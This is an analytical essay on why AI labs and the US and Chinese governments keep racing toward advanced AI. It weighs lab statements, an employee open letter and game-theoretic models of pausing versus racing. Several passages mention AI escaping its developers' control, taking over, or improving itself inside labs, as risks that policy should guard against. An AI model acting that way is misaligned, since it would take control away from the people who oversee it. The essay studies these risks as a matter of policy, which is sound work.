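At Davos in January, Hassabis said he thought he would back a pause if every other big company joined. Amodei said Anthropic could not simply slow down because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", as quoted by the podcast The AI Daily Brief. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he also thought people could learn to control AI if they worked together, but saw a risk of something going wrong if "we're all racing and we go so fast that there's no guardrails".

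On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause, as Axios noted. *When AI builds itself* sets two conditions. Systems must exist that let developers verify restraint around the world, and other developers at or near the frontier must verifiably slow down or pause. Anthropic "expects" that it would then do the same, which falls short of a promise. The company said it would not go first because, although one lab could pause immediately, this would mostly change who was in front, and if the least cautious developers caught up, everyone might be less safe.

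The day before, OpenAI had instead argued that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. This argument doesn't show whether OpenAI believed only governments could solve the problem or wanted to leave it to someone else.

The broadest statement came on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Employees of competing labs wrote in "Pacing the Frontier" that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said society might need the option to buy time, but every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Their one request was that the US government support an international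 effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development.

The AI workers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's help, but they did not ask anyone to slow down or pause now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not say what level of danger should trigger a slowdown, and they made no promises for themselves or their employers.

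The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, which had 1,324 signatures by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). In an early count reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz thought a much larger share of the best-known researchers had signed, and noted that Musk's AI company was missing.

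Many signatories explicitly described a collective action problem. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. In a comment preserved in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, felt that competition was forcing every lab to keep its work on catastrophic risks to a minimum. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who used to wish that big improvements in training were easier to find, wrote, "right now I kind of wish it was harder".

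Others signed with much less conviction. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlighted Danny Sawyer of Google, who feared that pacing could do more harm than good but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Dawn Song of Meta called pacing a potentially extreme measure that might never be necessary. One Anthropic employee did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Although they all signed, some of them would still answer "not now" if asked whether they would slow down alongside every rival.

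The statement is therefore good evidence that people across the labs worry about where AI is going, and weaker evidence that they already want to slow it down. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized it for playing down the danger. He described experts as divided between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2–20% and those who put it above 90%, and thought that a bridge would be closed at once if experts disagreed this way about its safety. Mowshowitz defended the wording as about the strongest that so many people would sign. Both could be right, because a statement vague enough for people with such different estimates to sign cannot show which of them would accept a slowdown.

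### What a conditional pledge is worth

Anthropic said in June that it would join a slowdown but not start one, which is roughly what a lab in a collective action problem would say. In a deadlock, where each lab prefers to continue even if the others would slow down too, an honest lab would refuse to join a slowdown.

A dishonest lab could also pledge to join a joint slowdown that it doesn't want. The pledge would please worried employees and regulators, and the lab would not have to act until its rivals and several governments had met conditions outside its control. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab wants a joint slowdown. If a lab that wants one would make the pledge 90% of the time, and a lab that doesn't would make it 60% of the time for the publicity, hearing the pledge should raise the observer's confidence that the lab wants a slowdown only to 60%.

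Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before it called for a coordinated pause. This timing does not show that the pledge was insincere, and a promise to stop work is unlikely to attract investors. But the promise would hardly worry investors who expected its conditions never to be met.

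OpenAI also signed another letter that summer, organized by Microsoft, which argued against restricting open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so they spread advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government. The two letters are compatible, since a government could pace the most advanced training and still let companies publish older models. But OpenAI was asking for the means to control the frontier while defending a practice that helps others catch up.

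Some of those who expressed concern also appear to have taken a risk or committed resources. Of the 1,134 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day, 267 withheld their names, which suggests that some of them thought signing might hurt them. Anthropic committed to research and help build the systems a verified slowdown would need. That work takes money and staff, and outsiders can see whether it happens.

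### Why the leaders don't just talk to each other

If labs would all gain from slowing down together, they have a reason to arrange it. Askell and colleagues likewise concluded that companies should be willing to invest in cooperation as long as they get more out of it than they put in. American nuclear operators, for example, have an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. It has worked better than a similar program in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can back it up with penalties.

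In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why the leading AI labs had managed so little coordination. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei are among those supposedly trapped in the race, and all four say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. They are rich, powerful and clever, and one of them has been on a world champion team at Diplomacy, a board game about making alliances. Grace asked whether a pause would really not happen if the four talked it over and agreed to one, and whether they could win over the other people they needed or work out how to check on each other. She did not feel that they were bringing their "A game" to the problem.

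Her essay consists mostly of questions, and it leaves open whether the leaders don't want a pause or haven't tried hard enough to get one. In her earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace described a friend who responds to the idea of a trip to the beach by mentioning a package due later, the wind and a jacket that needs washing. Once those problems are solved, the friend says it will soon be dinner time. The friend may not want to go, or may habitually look for reasons why things can't happen. Lab leaders who list the obstacles to a slowdown could likewise not want one, or could have the same habit.

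The earlier essay also disputes that AI is an arms race. It argues that if advanced AI would almost certainly kill whoever built it, as in the deadliest version of Grace's toy game, people could avoid building it without a treaty, just as they avoid eating sand because nearly everyone knows it is bad for them. This argument is stronger against people who expect catastrophe and build anyway than against Amodei, whose 2023 estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe leaves a good chance that the winner of the race would survive and benefit.

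Grace tried a milder case in a spreadsheet. It assumes that AI nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future for a while. Your rival puts no effort into safety, and putting all of yours into it lowers your chance of building AGI first from 50% to zero. The best choice in the model is still to put all your effort into safety, because your research then brings the rival's winning system halfway to full safety, whereas if you race, one of you wins with an unsafe system.

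The result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace warned that her models were probably not very good. Even so, the case is a useful check on labs that blame competition. A rival's racing does not by itself show that a lab must race too, even if the lab cares only about its own outcome.

She also guessed in 2022, without much evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant lab leaders of the danger would produce a decent slowdown. That now looks too optimistic, because by July 2026 several of the most important leaders were publicly worried and development had not slowed. Either their worry was too mild to make them want a slowdown, or something else prevented one.

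### The obstacles

Antitrust law may be one obstacle. Penington and another signatory, Stephanie Chan of Google, both named it as a difficulty, since it can forbid competitors from agreeing on how fast they will work. But the labs were free to ask the government for help, and Altman said in July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Legal risk also explains the lack of an agreement better than the lack of a plan, because designing a way to slow down is a smaller step than agreeing to do it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start on the design voluntarily, before the government got involved. State lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws in the country went further in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), urging labs to work together on pacing themselves.

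Investors are another constraint, because the four leaders do not have equal control over their companies. Hassabis runs a division of Google and could not commit the rest of the company on his own. A joint slowdown would keep each lab from losing ground to the others, but they would still owe money for computing power. They could, however, use that power to serve customers with existing models while training slowed. Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training, so a chief executive can evidently stop for a while without a rival's promise to do the same.

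The risk of secret training is harder to dismiss. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that the chips and data have many other uses, and that a lab that continued in secret could take the lead. Countries have verified limits on other complex technologies, as they did under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but they took decades to build the necessary equipment and trust.

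How much this matters depends on whether a lab would gain by cheating even if it trusted its rival. If it would not, as in the two-lab example with a 60% risk, a detailed public promise might create enough confidence, provided that hundreds of worried employees could expose a secret run. Anthropic's leaders could then start with much less than worldwide verification. Their demand for worldwide verification is more reasonable if they think a lab would still gain by cheating.

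New competitors could also take the leaders' place if the leaders stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI whom Grace quotes, predicted that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He expected five more developers to be able to do it within two years of the first. On this view, even a perfect agreement among the leaders would only delay the catastrophe.

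Grace thinks time is worth a lot, because a year's delay gives eight billion people another year to improve the situation, and politics and public opinion can change quickly. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that developers are wrong to believe stopping is impossible. If nobody could get the huge numbers of chips and the energy that large data centers need, the race could not continue at anything like its current pace. Controlling chips takes governments, so Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei could not do it by themselves. The threat of new competitors is therefore a good reason to doubt that an agreement among them would last, but it should not stop them from seeking a short one.

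The remaining obstacle is rivals abroad, which Amodei named at Davos. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI who signed the July statement, thought that American labs could coordinate, perhaps quite easily, and that an arms race with China was a much larger threat. If Zhao is right, competition among the American labs is not the main reason they haven't slowed down. The main reason could be fear of China, or that they want a slowdown less than they say.

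Grace also doubted that competition with China rules out restraint. She asked whether the country's leader was beyond reason, or whether the Americans had nothing he wanted. In 2022 she had argued that if only fear of China keeps the United States from limiting AI, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both countries slow down and expect the Americans to agree. Her argument assumes that Chinese leaders see enough danger to make the offer, and that the Americans want a slowdown more than they want to stay ahead.

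## The United States and China: rival interests or a misjudged race

If fear of China is the main reason American labs don't slow down, the motives of the two governments matter more than those of the labs. Many in Washington believe the United States has to race however dangerous AI may be, because the country that builds the most advanced AI first could dominate the one that held back. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the government's 2025 AI plan called winning the race imperative.

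Some philosophers reply that racing is a mistake even for a government that cares only about its own country. If they are right, leaders have misjudged their countries' interests, and a government that saw this would want to hold back as long as it could trust its rival to do the same. This is a third explanation of the race, besides disagreement about risk and a collective action problem.

### The case for racing

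Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out and then criticize the argument for racing. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, and that the only country to control it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. It also assumes that a nation's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that some other country is racing for it or probably will.

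Many who accept the argument also agree that AI could escape human control, but they expect technical research to prevent this. They doubt that delay would help, because they think researchers need the strongest models, both to study and to use as assistants.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the following payoffs to this view. The first number in each cell is the state's payoff and the second is its rival's. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

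| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A country that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who believes the argument should therefore welcome a limit that reliably binds both countries, since each would get 3 instead of 2. An official who opposes even that must have another reason, such as doubting the danger or doubting that anyone could enforce the limit.

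### Why racing might be a mistake

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that AI with the wrong goals could take over, that whoever controls AGI could abuse it, that a rival could start a war to stop it from being finished, and that people could gradually lose control as AI disrupts institutions or makes more of their decisions. Research that makes AI follow its users' intentions addresses only the first danger. The others also require laws, treaties and public debate, which are hard to speed up.

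Racing could also destabilize nuclear deterrence. If AI helped one country locate another's submarines and missiles, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and might treat an ambiguous signal as an attack.

Faster progress also does not necessarily help safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one arrives. Tests for dangerous capabilities are also little use to a country that cannot risk stopping when a model fails one.

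For these reasons Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better choice for each state, since it gets 1 rather than 0 if the other races and 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back. A more dangerous race therefore gives both states more to gain from an agreement, but does not make the agreement easier to keep.

They then question whether winning the race would bring domination. A small lead might not be enough, because military strength also depends on having many weapons, and robotics has advanced slowly. A large lead would be hard to keep, because rivals could steal a model, train their own on its answers, or sabotage the data center where it runs. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, well below the level needed to stop a determined state. AI that rapidly improved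 itself might create a large lead, but it would also be harder to control, so the winning country might not be in charge of it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is correct only if a dominant strategy must always do better than the alternative. When its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether or not it races, but when its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A government worried that its rival might race would therefore still race.

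Their last step turns the game into a stag hunt by raising the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risks and build trust. If the numbers are taken literally, a state should hold back whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

This last step is also the weakest. It is based on the benefits of successful cooperation, but defenders of racing doubt that cooperation can succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that Cold War rivals cooperated, but they do not estimate how likely cooperation is this time. They are undecided about instead deterring a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI projects, because the threat could escalate to nuclear war. They also take no position on whether a state should race if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

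On that last case, they argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. In 2025 they thought that no AGI race was under way, and cited research that found no public evidence that China was pursuing one. But late that year the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese company, announced a plan to work toward superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

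Their matrix understates their case in one respect. In it, the danger lowers the payoff only when both countries race, but a lone racer could also lose control of its AI, and the country that held back would suffer too. In the two-lab example, where a single racer is enough to cause a catastrophe, a high enough risk produces a stag hunt without any bonus for cooperation. Whether the countries face a stag hunt then depends on the size of the risk, which people who favor racing usually think is small.

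Doubts about the prize also weaken the case for some of the risks. If AGI would not bring domination, a country that misused it could do less damage, and its rivals would have less reason to start a war, although they could still start one if they wrongly believed it would. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, largely avoids this difficulty because its argument works even if the prize is enormous. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, the others have a strong reason to attack before it is finished. Racing is therefore dangerous for the same reason it is attractive, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt.

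That argument is weakest if the leader expects to finish before anyone can react. The threat is credible only if a rival would notice how close the leader is and would rather risk nuclear war than be dominated. A leading government that doubts either condition will discount the threat.

### When self-interest favors a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad losing control would have to be before a selfish state would prefer to pause. Dung is one of its seven authors, and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

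In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and a state that pauses may still finish first. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer a catastrophe. There is no such risk if the winner paused. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets 1 − W. In a catastrophe, each state gets −C. W is 1 when the winner takes everything.

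A state should join its rival in pausing when

C > (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × q − 1

where r is the 15% risk and q is the chance that the rival would win if both states made the same choice. The last term, σ, measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is large, extra speed does less to decide the winner.

Suppose the states are equally advanced, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formula then gives a threshold of about 1.6, so a state should pause alongside its rival only if a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Below that threshold, both states race. Under a second formula in the paper, a state should pause even while its rival races if a catastrophe is more than about 8.9 times as bad. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in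 a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

A smaller prize or more uncertainty makes a pause easier to reach. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. It falls by about the same amount if the uncertainty, σ, doubles and the winner still takes everything.

The model measures C from the position of a state that has lost the race safely, so even a leader who thinks a catastrophe means extinction could put C below 1.6. A leader who thought foreign domination was nearly as bad as extinction would put C close to zero and race. Some Americans who argue for racing come close to this view, since they see the survival of the free world as the stake.

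The 15% figure matters even more. The paper derives it from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, though it reports that median forecasts of extinction itself are often around 5%. The model also uses one number for both the risk a state accepts and the speed it gains by racing, so lowering the risk also lowers the speed. If a state could gain the same speed at a 5% risk, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 6.8, and at a 1% risk it would rise to about 38. A government that thought the risk was zero would never have a reason to pause.

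*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* therefore gives the conditions for a moratorium without showing that they hold. It acknowledges that the room for one currently appears limited. Its argument that this room is growing relies largely on open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments created from 2023 onward, which are better evidence of concern than of willingness to stop.

The formula also implies that, in a race with a clear leader, the country that is behind is much harder to persuade to pause. If the leader would win an even contest 80% of the time, it should join a pause once C exceeds about 0.04, because it will probably win anyway. The follower should join only if C exceeds about 3.1. But the model holds the lead fixed, whereas a real leader that slowed by itself would lose ground.

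### How far a lead can stretch

When ChinaTalk asked Amodei about American safety laws, he accepted that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also wants pacing to preserve America's lead, so in his view democracies can slow down without China only by as much as they are ahead.

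Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and halves its speed while China carries on as before. China catches up after 24 months, by which time American AI is 12 months behind where it would have been. At three-quarters speed, the lead lasts 48 months, but the total delay is still 12 months. However much the leader slows, it can gain no more time than its lead, and it must gain less to stay ahead.

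The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which the United States gains a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in its chip export controls and stopping Chinese labs from training on American models' answers. In a second scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese labs nearly catch up. Even in the first scenario, the extra year or two of safety work that Amodei wants would use up the whole lead.

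This is why he asks Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Export controls also benefit Anthropic commercially by holding back foreign competitors, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

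The limit is looser if China's speed depends on America's. The essay *America First* suggests that coordination among American labs alone might slow the frontier and still preserve their lead, if foreign labs build on what becomes public through American models. Its author calls this speculation and would like someone to measure the dependence. There is some evidence that Chinese labs depend on American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If half of China's speed came from American models, a 12-month lead would allow 24 months of delay.

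But the essay also describes a scenario in which labs release new capabilities more slowly while progressing internally at nearly the same pace. That could protect the lead while recursive self-improvement continued inside the labs.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and engineering talent matter too. If a short lead brings little power, the United States could use up its own lead without losing much. And if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those other factors, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that Americans would still control it.

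Trying to extend the American lead may also provoke China. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war. The accusation is unfair, since Amodei's plan includes coordination with China. Still, while export controls give the United States more time to slow down alone, they also give China a reason to believe that the United States is trying to dominate it. Amodei's plan works best if China wants a safety agreement enough to accept one while the controls stay in place.

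### What the two governments have said and done

The two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai found that the May meeting helped make talks on AI more pragmatic, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, argued in 2025 that the two countries could keep AI under control if they worked together.

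Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, urged both sides to discuss the loss of control over AI and ways to moderate the speed of its development. It did not expect a treaty but saw signs of an opportunity. But on September 14 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

Ten days later Xi Jinping told Trump at the White House that AI must stay under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he wanted the two countries to continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse. He also said they should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". The ministry's passage on AI contains nothing about slowing down.

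Xi wanted the United States to loosen its limits on exports of advanced chips, according to *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi but says little* (Madhani, Tang and Price, 2026). Xi said he hoped for "a race of catching up with one another" rather than a wrestling match that one side wins. Around the time of the visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't require either country to slow AI development.

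On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Amodei thought the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

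Both descriptions can be true, since outside checks on how a company works don't necessarily limit how fast it works. Meta signed the Accord two weeks after Zuckerberg declined to join a coordinated slowdown. The Accord is therefore evidence that the administration wants some safety measures, but not that it wants slower development.

In early November, Trump told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He also rejected global rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

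The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even a signed agreement would concern the use of AI in war and would not limit how fast either country develops it.

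### Which explanation fits each government

Disagreement about risk fits the American government's position best, at least at the top. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax would not slow down even if China did. Trump's November remark about guardrails sounds more like a collective action problem, because he made his consent depend on the effect on the lead over China. But two weeks later he rejected global rules, which should have interested him if China were the only obstacle, since such rules could bind both countries.

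He may have doubted that China would obey them, or opposed regulation whatever the risk. He may also have been bargaining, since a government that wants a deal has reason to hide how much it wants one. His statements are not enough to tell these motives apart. They also don't show what the rest of the government thinks, and members of both parties in Congress have taken the danger more seriously than he has.

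China's position is harder to classify. Its leaders talk as if they would slow down if others did, and in the moratorium model a follower agrees to pause only if it fears catastrophe more than the leader does. Xi's appeals would be strong evidence of such fear if they included a limit on Chinese labs. Calls for dialogue and human control commit China to little. A government with no intention of slowing down could make them too, because they would help China catch up if they made Washington more cautious or more willing to sell chips.

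"Human control" is also ambiguous. It could mean preventing superintelligent AI from escaping its developers, or keeping officials in charge of weapons and information. Someone who worries only about the second has no particular reason to slow the training of new models.

The third explanation differs from the others because whether a government is making a mistake depends on how large the risk is. If the risk is near 15% and Trump thinks it is near zero, the United States is misjudging its interest, and to an outside observer this looks exactly like disagreement. Better evidence of danger could then change American policy without changing what the government values. If the risk is very small, a government that races for a large prize is not making a mistake by its own standards.

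An offer to give something up would reveal more about both governments than another statement of principle. China could offer to cap its largest training runs if the United States did the same, and the United States could offer to sell China more chips in return for such a cap. A government that refused a fair and adequately verifiable version of that trade would find it much harder to blame its rival for the race.

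## What game-theoretic models of the race show

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to work out when labs or governments would want to race and when they would be trapped in a race they dislike. They specify who is racing, what each competitor can choose, and what each stands to gain or lose. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor would gain by changing course alone. A collective action problem is an equilibrium that is bad for everyone in it. The two-lab example was a very small model, and the published ones add more competitors, secrecy and the passage of time.

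### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds its AI first. If that team chose safety s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

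A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI, where e measures the enmity between them, or how far their aims conflict. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters. Cutting safety can add at most 1 to a team's score, so a weak team usually can't catch up that way when μ is large.

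Suppose no team knows how capable any of the teams is, itself included. In equilibrium all n teams choose the same safety level, so each wins 1/n of the time. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

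s = μ / (en)

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Each of the five teams is unlikely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks that would make a win more dangerous. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster to zero with two teams and to 60% with five, because losing to a rival is less bad.

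The teams know how the danger depends on safety, and they take the risk anyway. In the 50% case, each team expects a payoff of 0.25, because it has an even chance of winning and its AI has an even chance of working. If both teams chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5. This is a collective action problem without disagreement about risk, but the model leaves little room for disagreement because it gives every team the same correct view of the risk.

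In the model, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams cut safety much, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Adding teams raises the risk, as people usually fear, mainly when a team can make up for low capability by cutting safety.

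### More firms, more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety spending lowers the risk of what they call doom but makes the firm reach AGI later. The first firm to reach AGI wins a very large prize, while doom harms every firm, including those that never entered the race.

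When more firms share the same total resources, each spends a larger part of its budget on speed. AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, published an account of the paper in which Dziuda explained why. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so once others are racing, the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

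As an invented example, suppose AGI has a 60% chance of causing doom, which gives every firm a payoff of −10, and otherwise gives the winner 10 and the loser nothing. A firm that builds AGI unopposed expects −2, and a firm that stays out while its rival builds it expects −6. If two equal firms race, each expects −4, so joining a rival's race is better than staying out, as long as joining doesn't raise the risk much. But if neither races, both get 0, which is better than the −2 from racing alone. The game is therefore a stag hunt, in which each firm will hold back if it is confident that the other will too.

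This could explain why lab leaders warn about AI while spending billions on it. It also makes their support for regulation easier to believe, since a rule that binds every firm relieves the pressure on each. UChicago Harris adds that if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but that the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms can put more into safety work as well as speed.

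Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, studied when firms release AI that might be unsafe. A first-mover advantage can lead firms to release too early, but a firm may also wait to learn from what goes wrong with a rival's release. Racing is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. The usual result that more competition makes firms hurry therefore depends on firms gaining more from going first than from learning from a rival.

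### When two firms can hold each other back

In a model where firms choose only once, they cannot reward a rival's restraint or respond when it cheats. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change their speed at any moment to anything between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Each firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant rate g < 1.

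There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate λ (the hazard), and permanently end both firms' profits. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

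Two firms that start level at the threshold can both race forever, or they can pace, moving at speed g so that they never pass the threshold. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is constant and each firm now earns 1 a year. If both race, profits grow at α − β, while discounting and the hazard reduce what future profits are worth, so racing is worth

1 / (r − α + β + λ).

If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but there is no hazard, so pacing is worth

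1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Suppose r = 0.15, α − β = 0.10 and g = 0.5. Profits then grow by 10% a year in a race and 5% a year under pacing. Pacing is worth 10, while racing is worth 12.5 if λ = 0.03 and 7.7 if λ = 0.08. The two are equal at λ = 0.05, which is the annual growth the firms give up by pacing.

A hazard of 0.03 a year means a 26% chance of disaster within ten years, and a hazard of 0.08 means a 55% chance. Even at 0.03, a race that never stopped would eventually end in disaster. The firms accept this because they care much more about profits in the next few years than about profits in later decades.

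Two firms that agree about the profits, the discount rate and the speed of safety research can therefore still want opposite things if they estimate the hazard differently. A firm that puts λ at 0.03 prefers that both race, while one that puts it at 0.08 prefers that both pace. Fudenberg and Koh do not model this case, since both of their firms know the true hazard, but their formulas show that a small difference in estimates can produce a disagreement that no treaty could resolve.

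Faster safety research could make both firms want to pace, even if neither changes its estimate of the hazard. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the firms can pace at a higher speed, and pacing is worth 14.3. Each firm then prefers pacing if it puts the hazard above 0.02, so the firm that puts it at 0.03 now wants to pace as well.

### Stuck in a race that neither wants

Firms that prefer a shared slowdown may still not achieve one. Fudenberg and Koh looked for equilibria to find out what the firms would do, and found two cutoffs that divide the possible hazards into three regions. With α = 0.20 and β = 0.10, which fit the numbers above, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.10.

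| Hazard | What both firms prefer | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.05 | Both race | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | Both pace | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α, here 0.10 | Both pace | Pacing only |

(If the hazard grows as the firms move further beyond the threshold, the cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

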